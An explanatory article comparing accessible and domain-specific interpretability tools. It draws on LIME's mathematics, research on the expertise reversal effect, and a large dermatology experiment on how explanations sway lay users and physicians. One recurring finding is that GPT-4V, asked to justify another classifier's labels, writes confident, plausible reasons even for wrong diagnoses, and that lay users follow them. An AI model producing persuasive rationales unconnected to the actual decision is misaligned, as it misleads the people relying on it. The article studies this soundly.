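# Accessible versus domain-specific interpretability tools

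## The choice between accessible and specialist tools

Interpretability tools are methods and interfaces that show why an AI model gave a particular output. Some are general-purpose tools, which work on many models and subjects and are usually visually simple. Others are domain-specific, designed around the concepts, data and tasks of one profession, such as radiology or fraud detection. Many people assume there is a trade-off in which simple tools reach a wide public but give experts too little, and specialist tools do the reverse.

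*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a prototype that estimates how likely a patient with heart failure is to decompensate, which is when the heart can no longer meet the body's needs. The model uses seven blood values, including creatinine, potassium and NT-proBNP (a marker that rises when the heart is under strain), and returns a percentage. The researchers showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals one prediction as a bar chart, with a coloured bar for each blood value's contribution.

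Most of them liked it, and 12 of the 15 ranked it first among the three explanations they saw. A nurse said it lacked the normal ranges, and a cardiologist wanted the trajectory, because a steep rise can matter more than a single reading. Another cardiologist, with 40 years in practice, got little from a probability of 83% but would call the patient at once if told that the risk had gone up tenfold.

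An explanation of the same prediction that met all those requests might read, "NT-proBNP is far above the normal limit and has tripled since the last visit, creatinine is also rising, and the picture fits fluid overload." (This example is invented; the prototype produced nothing like it.) A cardiologist could act on that more easily than on seven bars. But Haas and colleagues had only single laboratory results, not series over time, to train the model on, so a rise since the last visit played no part in the score. The explanation could be true of the patient and still have low fidelity, meaning it does not match what the model computes.

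The two accounts also differ in format, since one is a chart and the other is prose. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) found that members of the public and medical students reported understanding another method better than SHAP, the method behind the bar chart, but this seemed to be mainly because they preferred text. A researcher who compares a chart with a clinical paragraph therefore cannot tell whether content or format caused a difference in the results.

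### What the common explanations take in and show

SHAP takes a trained model and the input values of a case, and gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. An explanation of this form is called a feature attribution. *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* explains that SHAP gets these numbers by running the model on different sets of inputs and averaging each input's contribution. In an invented example, a model uses only two blood values, NT-proBNP and creatinine. The model predicts 45% with neither value (the average over all patients), 70% with NT-proBNP alone, 50% with creatinine alone, and 83% with both. NT-proBNP adds 25 points if it comes first and 33 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 29. Creatinine adds 5 or 13, so its SHAP value is 9. The two SHAP values add up to 38 points, the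 difference between 45% and 83%.

LIME also produces a feature attribution. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simpler model to those outputs, balancing closeness to the original model against simplicity. The simpler model's weights are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME works with patches of the image (super-pixels) instead of single pixels. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives this as an example of moving an explanation out of the model's raw data and into a form people can read.

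*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, cautions that both methods approximate the model, do not describe causes, and can be unstable. A long bar for creatinine, for example, is not evidence that lowering creatinine would help the patient.

The usual choice for images is a saliency heatmap. Grad-CAM, the best-known method, uses a neural network's internal signals to colour the regions of an image that contributed most to its label. The viewer must still work out what the evidence in those regions was. According to *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantitative Skin Attributes* (2025), stray artefacts in the image can influence these maps, and the maps do not express the model's logic in terms that are meaningful to a clinician. On this view, a better explanation would state the presence, absence or value of concepts relevant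 to the diagnosis.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM with two other kinds of explanation on photographs of skin. The first searched a library of labelled images and showed those most similar to the new image. It showed only images with the label the model had predicted, so a wrong prediction would come with examples that seemed to support it. For the second, GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, wrote reasons for the prediction in ordinary sentences.

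Text of this sort can sound more specialist than any of the alternatives. That is a problem when the prediction is wrong, because professional vocabulary doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation or a correct answer. In one of their cases, the classifier mistook a benign but irregular mole for melanoma. The language model then generated text supporting that diagnosis on the basis of symmetry, colour and border, which are criteria dermatologists use.

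### What makes a tool specialist

A SHAP or LIME chart labels its bars with the names of the model's inputs, so the chart can be no clearer than those names. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, found this problem in five fields. In child welfare, a model used over 400 inputs to compute a risk score from 1 to 20, which helped screeners decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the inputs, one of which was labelled "role of child is sibling is FALSE", rather than from the model or the type of explanation.

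Rewording was part of the solution, and the screeners preferred a plain statement that the child has no siblings. In online education, merging raw counts into a concept that teachers already use, such as participation, helped more. In cardiac surgery, the team worked with six clinicians, who had 17.5 years of experience on average, and found that SHAP values for aggregated inputs were hard to interpret. A patient's pulse trace was often more useful than its mean. Security analysts got more from the relevant lines of the network logs than from the statistics that the model drew from them.

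None of these changes requires a new explanation algorithm, so general-purpose and domain-specific tools are ends of a range. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) offers a strict test for the specialist end, under which an explanation should describe the model only in the domain's own terms. The heart-failure chart passes only in part, because its labels are blood values that cardiologists read every day but its axis is in SHAP values. The survey also raises the harder question of what a specialist vocabulary would consist of in fields with little settled theory, such as predicting film ratings.

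### Three things that studies call expertise

A cardiologist with 25 years in practice looked at a chart and told Haas and colleagues, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." The cardiologist is a domain expert, skilled in the subject, but not a machine-learning expert, skilled in building and analysing models. A data scientist may be able to derive SHAP values on paper but not know whether a given potassium reading is cause for concern. A lay user has training in neither the subject nor machine learning.

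Seniority is a poor guide to the rest. Of the six cardiologists in the study with 30 or more years behind them, four had no experience with AI at work and two had some. The most junior, a year into the job, had some as well. (Using AI at work is, of course, a long way from knowing how a model computes its output.)

Practice with a tool is separate from knowledge of the subject or of machine learning, and people can pick it up quickly. Nobody in the study had used the prototype in real work, because it had not been deployed. The units and axis labels confused several participants, but after a brief explanation they could read the chart without being machine-learning experts. By contrast, the three fraud analysts in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) had taken part in an earlier experiment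 with the same explanation methods, so they had some practice as well as subject knowledge, whatever they knew about machine learning.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue that a single scale from novice to expert cannot describe what users know. They sort knowledge by kind and by context. Knowledge may be formal (theory from a long education), instrumental (skill in applying theory with tools) or personal (lived experience and values), and each kind may concern machine learning, the domain of the data, or the wider social setting. A doctor and a patient are both "end users" of a diagnostic model, yet they need different explanations. Skill can also transfer between tools. Doctors who have worked with other clinical instruments, for example, have learned to expect imperfect outputs and expect the same of AI.

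Most experiments measure expertise only as knowledge of the subject. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* divided ten clinicians by specialty and by whether they had ten years of experience. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the experts were primary care physicians, not dermatologists, and the beginners had no medical background. Lead author Orson Xu warns in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's news account of the study, that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Comparing doctors with the public cannot show whether a good grasp of machine learning would have protected the beginners.

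### Three levels of evaluation

Studies also differ in whether they involve people and, if so, what the participants do. The standard classification comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017).

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher instead computes a formal proxy for an explanation's quality, such as how few inputs the explanation mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this approach is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. It also suits methods that are not yet mature and cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

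Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay users, a proxy task, which is a simplified version of the real one. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and its explanation, or say what would have to change to flip the output. For the heart-failure model, volunteers could look at the blood values and the bars and guess whether the score passed 67%, the level at which the prototype alerts the doctor. These studies are inexpensive and can draw on a large pool of participants. They can show whether people understand the chart, but not whether patients would be better off.

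Application-grounded evaluation has domain experts work in the intended setting. Here, cardiologists would decide which patients to call, and the researcher would check whether deteriorating patients got attention in time. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept a shortened version of the task, provided domain experts do it. Amarasinghe and colleagues require the real task, real data and real users, along with a sound way to isolate what the explanation adds, because they think results from simplified settings do not carry over. Their stricter standard is safer for claims about professional work.

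Haas and colleagues had hoped to reach this level. Their participants were the right people, but they gave interviews about a prototype and did not treat any patients, so the researchers classed the study as a prototype-based qualitative evaluation. It yields self-reported measures, which are participants' own ratings of their understanding, trust or satisfaction. Even a study with real users may collect only these ratings, which are useful but don't measure performance.

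### Three testable claims

The supposed trade-off bundles together claims that could be true or false separately.

The first claim is that simpler tools reach more users. "Reach" can mean that more people understand the explanation or that more people adopt the tool, meaning they keep using it in real work. Evidence would count against the claim if it showed that lay users with the simple version were no better at predicting the model's behaviour, or at making their own decisions, than lay users with a fuller version, or that simple tools went unused outside the teams that build models. Suresh and colleagues give some reason to doubt the claim. They cite experiments in which simpler visuals for lay users were often not useful in practice, and they report that many organisations want to give users insight into their models but only the developers use the methods. In *Lightweight and interpretable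 edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model had written from SHAP values, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid, but this is not evidence that any of them used it.

The second claim, that simplicity makes a tool less useful to experts, has some theoretical support. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger and more sophisticated model if it confirms facts they know, and Sokol and Flach note that making an explanation less complex sometimes conflicts with fidelity. The interviews on heart failure support the claim only in part. The clinicians praised the bar chart for its quick overview but found the plainest explanation, a short if-then rule, too superficial. Simplicity can also depend on expertise. Replacing a long list of diseases with "neurological disorder"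 shortens the explanation for a doctor but may not help anyone else. The claim would fail if experts did their real task as well with the short explanation as with the detailed one, on the same model and in the same format, in a study large enough to detect a difference that matters. It would fail more clearly if they did better with the short one, for instance because it saved time or made errors easier to catch.

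The third claim is that specialist tools help experts more but spread less. To test the first part, a researcher would give the same kind of experts a specialist tool and a general-purpose one, with the model and its predictions held fixed. If the experts did as well or better with the general-purpose tool, that would count against the claim. Showing only that the general-purpose tool fails would not establish it. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP, LIME or a similar method helped fraud analysts, and they infer a need for methods that fit the particular use. The inference is reasonable, but they did not test such a method, and it might have failed too.

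The second half of the claim concerns adoption, which is fairly measured by the share of eligible people who keep using a tool. Total users would be a poor measure, because a tool for cardiac surgeons will have fewer users than one for everybody when there are few cardiac surgeons. The claim would be weaker if specialist tools did as well as general ones on the fairer measure, or if they moved into other professions without much redesign. Such a move is conceivable. Zytek and colleagues mention a tool for spotting anomalies in satellite signals, which its developers built with six satellite experts and then tested on 25 general users, with stock prices in place of the signals. But this was a user study, and it would take continued use by people in the second field, in their own work, to show adoption.

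## Arguments for and against a trade-off

Two arguments support a trade-off. The technical argument is that short explanations leave out information, which favours giving experts more detail. But the psychological argument is that extra help burdens people who don't need it, which often favours giving experts less.

### The cost of leaving things out

The trade-off is part of LIME's mathematics. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case as

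ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

"Argmin" means the choice of g that makes the sum in brackets as small as possible. The symbols mean the following:

- x is the case, and ξ(x) is the explanation that LIME returns for it.
- f is the original model, which turns a case into a number such as a probability.
- g is a candidate explanation, which is itself a small model, and G is the set of all candidates, such as all linear models.
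- πₓ is a measure of closeness to x, which gives more weight to LIME's altered copies of the case when they are near the original.
- L(f, g, πₓ) is the infidelity, or how badly g reproduces the outputs of f in the neighbourhood of x.
- Ω(g) is the penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.

For linear explanations, L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))². Here z is an altered copy of the case, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words or image patches that copy still contains. The penalty is zero if g uses K features or fewer and infinite otherwise, so LIME searches for the best-fitting linear model with at most K features.

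A stricter limit on the number of features can never improve the best achievable fit. Any model with at most two features also meets a limit of six, so a search under the looser limit includes every candidate allowed under the stricter one. If L*(K) is the lowest infidelity possible with at most K features, then L*(2) ≥ L*(6). The two are equal when the extra features don't improve the fit near x.

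This guarantee holds only for one model, one neighbourhood, one set of altered copies and one list of features. It also applies to the best possible explanation, which LIME may not find. Solving the problem exactly would take too long, so LIME first selects K features with Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits the weights by least squares. In principle, a larger K could therefore give a slightly worse fit.

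### An example with six features

Take an invented model that scores card payments for fraud. A payment with none of the six facts below gets a baseline of 0.20, and the bank blocks payments that score 0.45 or more. For one payment, the contributions are:

- new device, +0.20
- merchant abroad, +0.10
- customer for over ten years, −0.06
- payment at 3 a.m., +0.05
- amount typical for this customer, −0.04
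- delivery to the home address, −0.03

The total is 0.42, so the payment goes through. An analyst who sees only the two longest bars would add them to the baseline and get 0.50, which is above the threshold. The display omits a small contribution towards fraud and all the evidence against fraud, which totals 0.13.

The table shows what happens as bars are added to the display, longest first. The last column gives the typical error (root mean square) of the best linear model with that many features. The error is calculated assuming that each fact is present in half of the altered copies, independently of the others, and that all copies count equally.

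| Bars shown | Score the bars imply | Evidence against fraud on display | Typical error of the best refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | none | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0 |

The last column falls at every step, as the inequality requires, but the implied score does not. The score implied by three bars is closer to the true score than the score implied by four or five. Hiding bars on a finished chart differs from fitting a smaller model, because refitting adjusts the constant to allow for the missing facts. With two features, the constant drops from 0.20 to 0.16 and the implied score becomes 0.46, which is better than 0.50 but still on the wrong side of the threshold. The analyst also still sees no evidence against fraud.

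The bank could easily fix part of this problem by showing the two longest bars, then one bar for all other evidence of fraud (+0.05) and one for all other evidence against it (−0.13). Those four bars give exactly 0.42. The analyst would know that other facts mattered, but not which ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that the right limit depends on the audience. They suggest that machine-learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of how variables depend on each other), while laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. They also say that K, the number of features shown, could be as large as the user can handle, though they keep it constant in their own work. If a newcomer can take in two features and an analyst can use six, a tool with K fixed at two leaves out four features the analyst could use.

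A more faithful explanation is not always more useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out data. LIME's short list of influential words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These few words were enough to show that the accuracy figure was misleading. A longer list might have matched the classifier more closely, but it would hardly have changed the decision not to trust it.

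### Guidance that burdens experts

The psychological argument comes from research on teaching. In *The expertise reversal effect*, Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) reviewed evidence that techniques which work very well for inexperienced learners can fail to help experienced ones, or even harm them.

*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) attributes this to the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. Experts can treat many details as one unit because they have organised knowledge in long-term memory. Novices lack this knowledge, so without guidance they resort to trial and error, which can use up their working memory. An expert given the same guidance already knows most of it and has to match it against what they know, which takes effort that could have gone into the task. This may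 take more effort if the guidance describes the problem in a way that conflicts with the expert's own understanding. People with intermediate knowledge can use guidance for the unfamiliar parts and rely on their own knowledge for the rest.

*Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design*, a report of three experiments, starts with the hypothesis that less expert learners may need a diagram's accompanying text placed inside it, so that they don't have to combine two separate sources. More experienced learners may understand the diagram alone and do better without the text. Similarly, a patient might need a definition of creatinine beside the creatinine bar in the heart-failure chart, but a cardiologist would have to read past it.

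*A kind of expertise reversal effect* (Stiller and Jedlicka, 2010) compared learners who studied texts in a formal style with learners who studied them in a personal style. In the personal version, second-person possessives replaced 130 impersonal articles ("the" became "your"), and other second-person constructions replaced 24 third-person articles. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with the personal version at drawing, labelling, describing structures in words, and transfer (applying what they had learned to new problems). Learners with more prior knowledge also did better with it at drawing and labelling, but their descriptions of structures didn't change and their transfer got worse.

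Making 154 small wording changes helped one group on every measure and had mixed effects on the other. A researcher who tested only labelling would have concluded that the friendlier text was better for everyone. The experiment supports Kalyuga's mechanism less strongly, because replacing "the" with "your" adds no guidance for an expert to match against existing knowledge.

Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, describe numerous supporting studies and a large overall effect, but note that nobody had tested the effect by creating expertise experimentally. When researchers only compare people who already know different amounts, differences in interest or general ability could explain some of the result.

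### From teaching to decision support

"Expertise" can mean something different when the expertise reversal effect is applied to a clinic or a bank instead of a classroom. Kalyuga uses the word narrowly, for fluency in a specific class of tasks, so even preschool children could be experts at paper folding. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* also distinguishes this narrow skill from high-level professional expertise. In this sense, a cardiologist can be an expert on potassium and a novice at reading the axis of a SHAP chart. The theory therefore suggests leaving out the definition of potassium but keeping the note that explains the axis, at least until the cardiologist has read enough charts to find it redundant.

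Another difference is that research on the expertise reversal effect measures what people learn. *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment* (Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues, 2006), for example, compared three ways of using worked examples to teach electrical circuit analysis to people with low and high prior knowledge. A fraud analyst, by contrast, has the explanation on screen while making the decision and needn't remember it afterwards. An explanation that teaches an expert nothing could still help with the payment at hand, for instance by reminding them to check the delivery address.

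Most importantly, teaching materials are normally correct, and a model's output may not be. Kalyuga treats matching guidance against existing knowledge as a waste of limited resources, but in decision support this work is often the reason for providing an explanation. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The doctor can compare this with their own knowledge of flu and reject the prediction if the reasoning looks wrong. Overlap between the explanation and what the doctor already knows may therefore protect against over-reliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong, even if similar overlap only tires a student. The teaching studies suggest that checking the explanation takes the doctor extra effort, but they can't show whether that effort is worthwhile.

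### Ways around the trade-off

The expertise reversal effect counts against the view that simple tools shortchange experts. Explanations written for novices are often longer because they include definitions, normal ranges and intermediate steps. An analyst with fifty payments to review might prefer a chart with six bars and no captions, while a new colleague might want two bars with a sentence about each. A data scientist may still prefer a dense plot, but that preference doesn't show that the plot leads to better decisions. This fits with Sokol and Flach's suggestion to shorten an explanation by leaving out premises the user already knows, since experts know more of the premises and need fewer of them stated.

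Sokol and Flach's explainability fact sheets, a standard form for describing explanation methods, help to separate different qualities that are all called "simple". The form has separate entries for audience, complexity and parsimony. Audience covers how much background knowledge a person needs, and whether that knowledge concerns machine learning or the domain. Complexity is how difficult the content is. For an automated diagnosis, Sokol and Flach would by default mention observable symptoms rather than the biological processes behind them. Parsimony means making only as many points as are needed to fill the gaps in the user's knowledge.

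An explanation can be short and still require domain knowledge. In the sheet they completed for LIME, Sokol and Flach state that users need no knowledge of machine learning. They consider explanations of images and text suitable for any audience, but say that users of tabular data must know the domain well enough to understand the features. A chart with only two bars, for creatinine and NT-proBNP, is parsimonious, but most patients would learn nothing from it. Longer explanations aren't necessarily more difficult, either. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, cite user studies of rule-based models in which people did not find longer rules less plausible.

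#### Showing both levels

Another objection is that a tool can offer more than one level of detail. The first screen can show a summary, and users can then open the full set of contributions, the distribution of the data or the model's behaviour on other cases. Baniecki and colleagues go further and argue that any single explanation gives only one perspective and is prone to misunderstanding. Their software, modelStudio, produces a dashboard where users can rearrange several panels and switch between cases. The developers report that it is easy for non-technical users, but this is their own assessment.

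They also ran a user study on predictions of acute kidney injury. Participants began with the data, the prediction and a single explanation, then received complementary explanations. Their performance and confidence increased, which is evidence that more detail can help. But the researchers deliberately recruited machine-learning experts, so the study can't show that one dashboard serves both nephrologists and patients. The information also arrived in stages, so extra time spent on each case may have contributed to the improvement.

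Layering has drawbacks. Baniecki and colleagues criticise a rival, the What-If Tool, because its sophisticated interface becomes a barrier for non-technical users, and any dashboard could develop the same problem as its makers add panels. Choosing the right level for each user is also difficult. Sokol and Flach consider personalisation the hardest of their criteria to satisfy, because the system needs some account of what the user already knows. Letting users choose avoids this, but a newcomer may not know which panel to open. Layering removes the need to show everyone the same amount, but only if the first layer gives a fair summary to people who stop there. If it shows two bars that imply 0.50, an analyst in a hurry may block the payment without opening the second layer.

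#### Choosing better concepts

The inequality L*(2) ≥ L*(6) assumes a fixed list of features. A domain-specific tool may change that list, in which case a shorter explanation can also be more faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No number of LIME's image patches can express that the whole picture is brown, whereas the explanation "the photograph is sepia-toned" is both shorter and faithful to the model.

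The same thing can happen with numbers. In another invented fraud model, a new device or a new delivery address alone adds nothing to the score, but the two together add 0.30. Fraud analysts might recognise the combination as a sign that someone has taken over the account. If the four possible combinations are weighted equally, the best linear explanation using the two separate facts gives each a weight of 0.15, with a constant of −0.075, and is wrong by 0.075 in every combination. An explanation with the single feature "signs of account takeover" is exact, uses one weight where the general-purpose explanation uses two, and is in the analysts' own language.

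This is the best argument against a necessary trade-off, but it depends on the model using the expert's concept or one very close to it. The newsgroup classifier shows how this condition can fail. Suppose a scholar of religion had designed a specialist tool to explain posts through themes such as scripture, doubt and the afterlife. The themes would have been more meaningful than a list of words, but they would have hidden the classifier's reliance on "Posting". A plain list of words exposed the error because nobody had removed the words that seemed irrelevant to religion.

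### What the arguments predict

If the technical argument is right, removing bars should do the most harm when the hidden contributions are large and mostly have the same sign, and the score is near a threshold. Otherwise it may do very little harm. For example, another payment could also score 0.42, with contributions of +0.20, +0.04, −0.01 and −0.01. A reader who saw only the two largest bars would infer a score of 0.44, and the bank would make the same decision.

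The expertise reversal effect predicts that captions and definitions will improve the decisions of people who are new to the task and worsen, or at least slow, the decisions of people who are practised at it. Researchers would have to test both groups with and without these aids and compare the results by group, because an average over all participants could hide opposite effects. The argument about concepts predicts that a specialist explanation will beat a general-purpose one of the same length when its vocabulary matches what the model computes, but will mislead people when the model relies on something outside that vocabulary.

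None of this reasoning gives the size of the effect. The inequality gives only a direction, and it allows the difference to be zero. L is in squared units of the model's score, and no formula converts those units into missed frauds or wrong treatments. Sokol and Flach divide fidelity itself into soundness, which is truth to the model, and completeness, which is how well an explanation carries over to similar cases. They cite one group of researchers who would give up soundness first, and another who think the choice depends on the application. There is also no reason to expect the large effect found in studies of teaching to be the same size when an expert is checking a model that may be wrong.

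Whether there is a trade-off could also differ between two workplaces with the same tool. A bank whose payments nearly all score below 0.10 or above 0.90 would probably lose little by showing two bars, whereas a bank with many payments around 0.45 could block a lot of honest customers.

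## Experiments comparing domain experts with other users

Xu and colleagues ran one of the larger experiments on whether explanations affect experts and newcomers differently, as the expertise reversal effect predicts. They showed photographs of skin to 623 lay users, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students.

They also separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Otherwise, an explanation can look helpful just because it makes people follow an AI that is usually right, even if nobody understood the explanation.

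### How the dermatology experiments worked

The lay users each saw 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless nevus. Beforehand, they read about the standard warning signs, such as asymmetry and irregular borders, and practised on two examples.

The physicians and medical students also saw 12 photographs, but their task was much harder. They typed their three most likely diagnoses for each one, helped by an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. Ten of the photographs showed atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, and the other two showed other common conditions.

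The researchers fixed the rate of AI errors in advance by choosing which photographs to show. Every lay user saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones, while the expected average for physicians was 9.5 correct and 2.5 wrong. All the wrong predictions were actual model errors rather than diagnoses invented by the team.

Each participant got one of four kinds of help. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others saw the prediction along with a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images, or a list of reasons written by GPT-4V.

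A separate classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers then sent GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's label and asked it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its answer, so its explanation could be sensible dermatology without describing what the classifier had done. The prompt also asked for short bullet points listing only criteria GPT-4V was certain of, and Xu and colleagues accept that the prompt may have made the text sound more confident. The lay version followed the tutorial's checklist of warning signs, while the physicians' version was written for a reader with basic knowledge of dermatology. The two groups therefore read different text as well as doing different tasks.

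The experiment also varied when participants saw the AI's output. In the human-first order, they made a diagnosis alone, then saw the output and could change their answer. In the AI-first order, they saw the output from the start, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. Only the human-first order starts with an unaided decision, so the gains and losses from AI help were measured in that order.

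The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department. The main figures in the December 2025 preprint match those that Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives for the published version.

### Lay users followed the AI more, right or wrong

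Lay users got 69.7% of cases right without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, by kind of help for both lay users and physicians. The second-to-last column counts a physician's answer as correct if the first diagnosis was right, and the last column counts it as correct if any of the three was.

| Help | Lay users, AI right | Lay users, AI wrong | Lay users, all cases | Physicians, first diagnosis | Physicians, any of three |
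|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

None of the three explanations both increased lay users' gains and shrank their losses, as an explanation that helped them judge the AI would. Each larger gain came with a larger loss, and the loss was always about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. The explanations seem to have changed how much people followed the AI without changing how well they could tell when to follow it.

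The table makes the ranking of the explanations look more certain than it is. Written reasons did not differ significantly from the bare prediction when the AI was right (p = 0.18) or when it was wrong (p = 0.11). Only the combined swing differed significantly, and it was 11.3 points wider with written reasons (p = 0.03). Written reasons also did not differ significantly from the heatmap or the similar images in either situation.

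Written reasons led to better results across all cases because the AI was right in ten of the twelve. If the gains when the AI was right and the losses when it was wrong stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, lay users with written reasons would do worse than lay users with no AI once the AI was right less than about 61% of the time. Nobody tested this, and people might well stop trusting an AI that was wrong so often.

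The term "over-reliance" does not fully fit the lay users' behaviour, because participants averaged 75.8% with the AI's help and would have scored 83.3% by agreeing with it every time. However, they would then have accepted all of the AI's mistakes.

Accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed cancer and a false alarm. AI help mainly reduced lay users' false alarms. It improved their accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points, but on melanomas by only 0.5 points, which was not a significant change.

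#### Poor explanations and misplaced confidence

Three dermatologists rated the heatmaps, similar images and written reasons for correctness and informativeness, with only fair to moderate agreement. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay users gained about 11 points more from written reasons than from heatmaps, and 9 points more than from similar images. When the explanation was good, written reasons had no significant advantage over either. Lay users seem to have found the written reasons convincing even when the dermatologists did not.

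GPT-4V wrote each of these explanations once, without selection or refinement, and the dermatologists graded them afterwards. The preprint therefore does not support Digital Health Insights' description of the explanations as intentionally low quality. This makes the finding more worrying, because ordinary use of the same model could produce explanations just as poor.

Written reasons also weakened the match between lay users' confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens because text leaves users little to work out for themselves. Users have to interpret a heatmap or compare similar images, but a list of reasons already connects what is in the photograph to a conclusion. A phrase like "irregular border" can also lead people to see an ambiguous edge as irregular.

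On this basis, the researchers suggest giving the public less narrative explanations that encourage active comparison, such as similar images. But their results give little support for using similar images, since lay users who saw them lost 17.0 points when the AI was wrong, more than those who saw a heatmap or only the prediction. Showing images with both labels, rather than only the predicted one, might encourage a real comparison, but the experiment didn't test this.

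### What the physicians' results can show

Physicians gained much more from the AI than lay users did, largely because the physicians had more room to improve. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1%. With AI, the first figure rose by 21.5 percentage points and the second by 43.5.

Written reasons helped physicians the least on both measures, the opposite of the result for lay users. Physicians did best with the heatmap when all three diagnoses were counted, and MIT's statement that clinicians did best with only a prediction is true only of the first diagnosis. The 8.1-point difference between written reasons and the bare prediction was not significant. If the 153 physicians were spread evenly over the eight combinations of explanation and order, each combination had about 19 people, so the experiment could easily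 have missed a real difference of this size.

These results are therefore weak evidence that explanations hinder physicians. They also count slightly against the claim that simplicity disadvantages experts, because physicians with the simplest display did about as well as those shown more. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, by contrast, 76 dermatologists were right slightly more often with specialist explanations (82.7%) than with plain AI support (79.9%).

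#### Resilience or a low starting point

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience and say that physicians use an explanation to check a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas lay users form their opinion from it.

This may be right, but at least part of the result has a simpler explanation. Physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers to lose. If the cases that the AI got wrong were about as hard for them as the others, the worst possible advice could have lowered their accuracy by around 11 percentage points, compared with around 70 for lay users. A physician who first typed "psoriasis" for a case of Lyme disease and then switched to the AI's wrong prediction of pityriasis rosea would have followed bad advice, but their score would not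 have changed because both answers were wrong.

Counting how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis would separate these explanations. Testing specialists would also help. HealthDay's *Deep Learning Improves Diagnostic Accuracy for Skin Diseases* (2024) reports an experiment in which 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians could each give up to four diagnoses per image. Without AI, the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary care physicians 19%. Dermatologists would have more correct answers to lose, so it would be more impressive if wrong advice did not affect them.

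Physicians also seem to have ignored a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about 80% of cases, but physicians using it were right in only 33% with their first diagnosis and in about 60% with at least one of their three. Many may have listed their own diagnosis first and the AI's below it, which could explain the gap between 33% and 60%. That is a sensible way to use a list of possibilities, but in a clinic the patient's treatment may depend on which diagnosis the doctor tries first.

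Judged by accuracy alone, written reasons would have seemed the least useful option for physicians, but they did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written reasons. The benefit remained when the AI was wrong, whereas the other kinds of help made confidence match accuracy less closely. Well-matched confidence matters because doctors who recognize that they are unsure can order a biopsy or refer the patient.

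### Medical students as a bridge

The lay users and physicians did different tasks, so the difference between them could come from the task instead of their expertise. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to medical students and compared how often people in each group deferred to the AI. They classed participants as deferential if they answered incorrectly on every case the AI got wrong.

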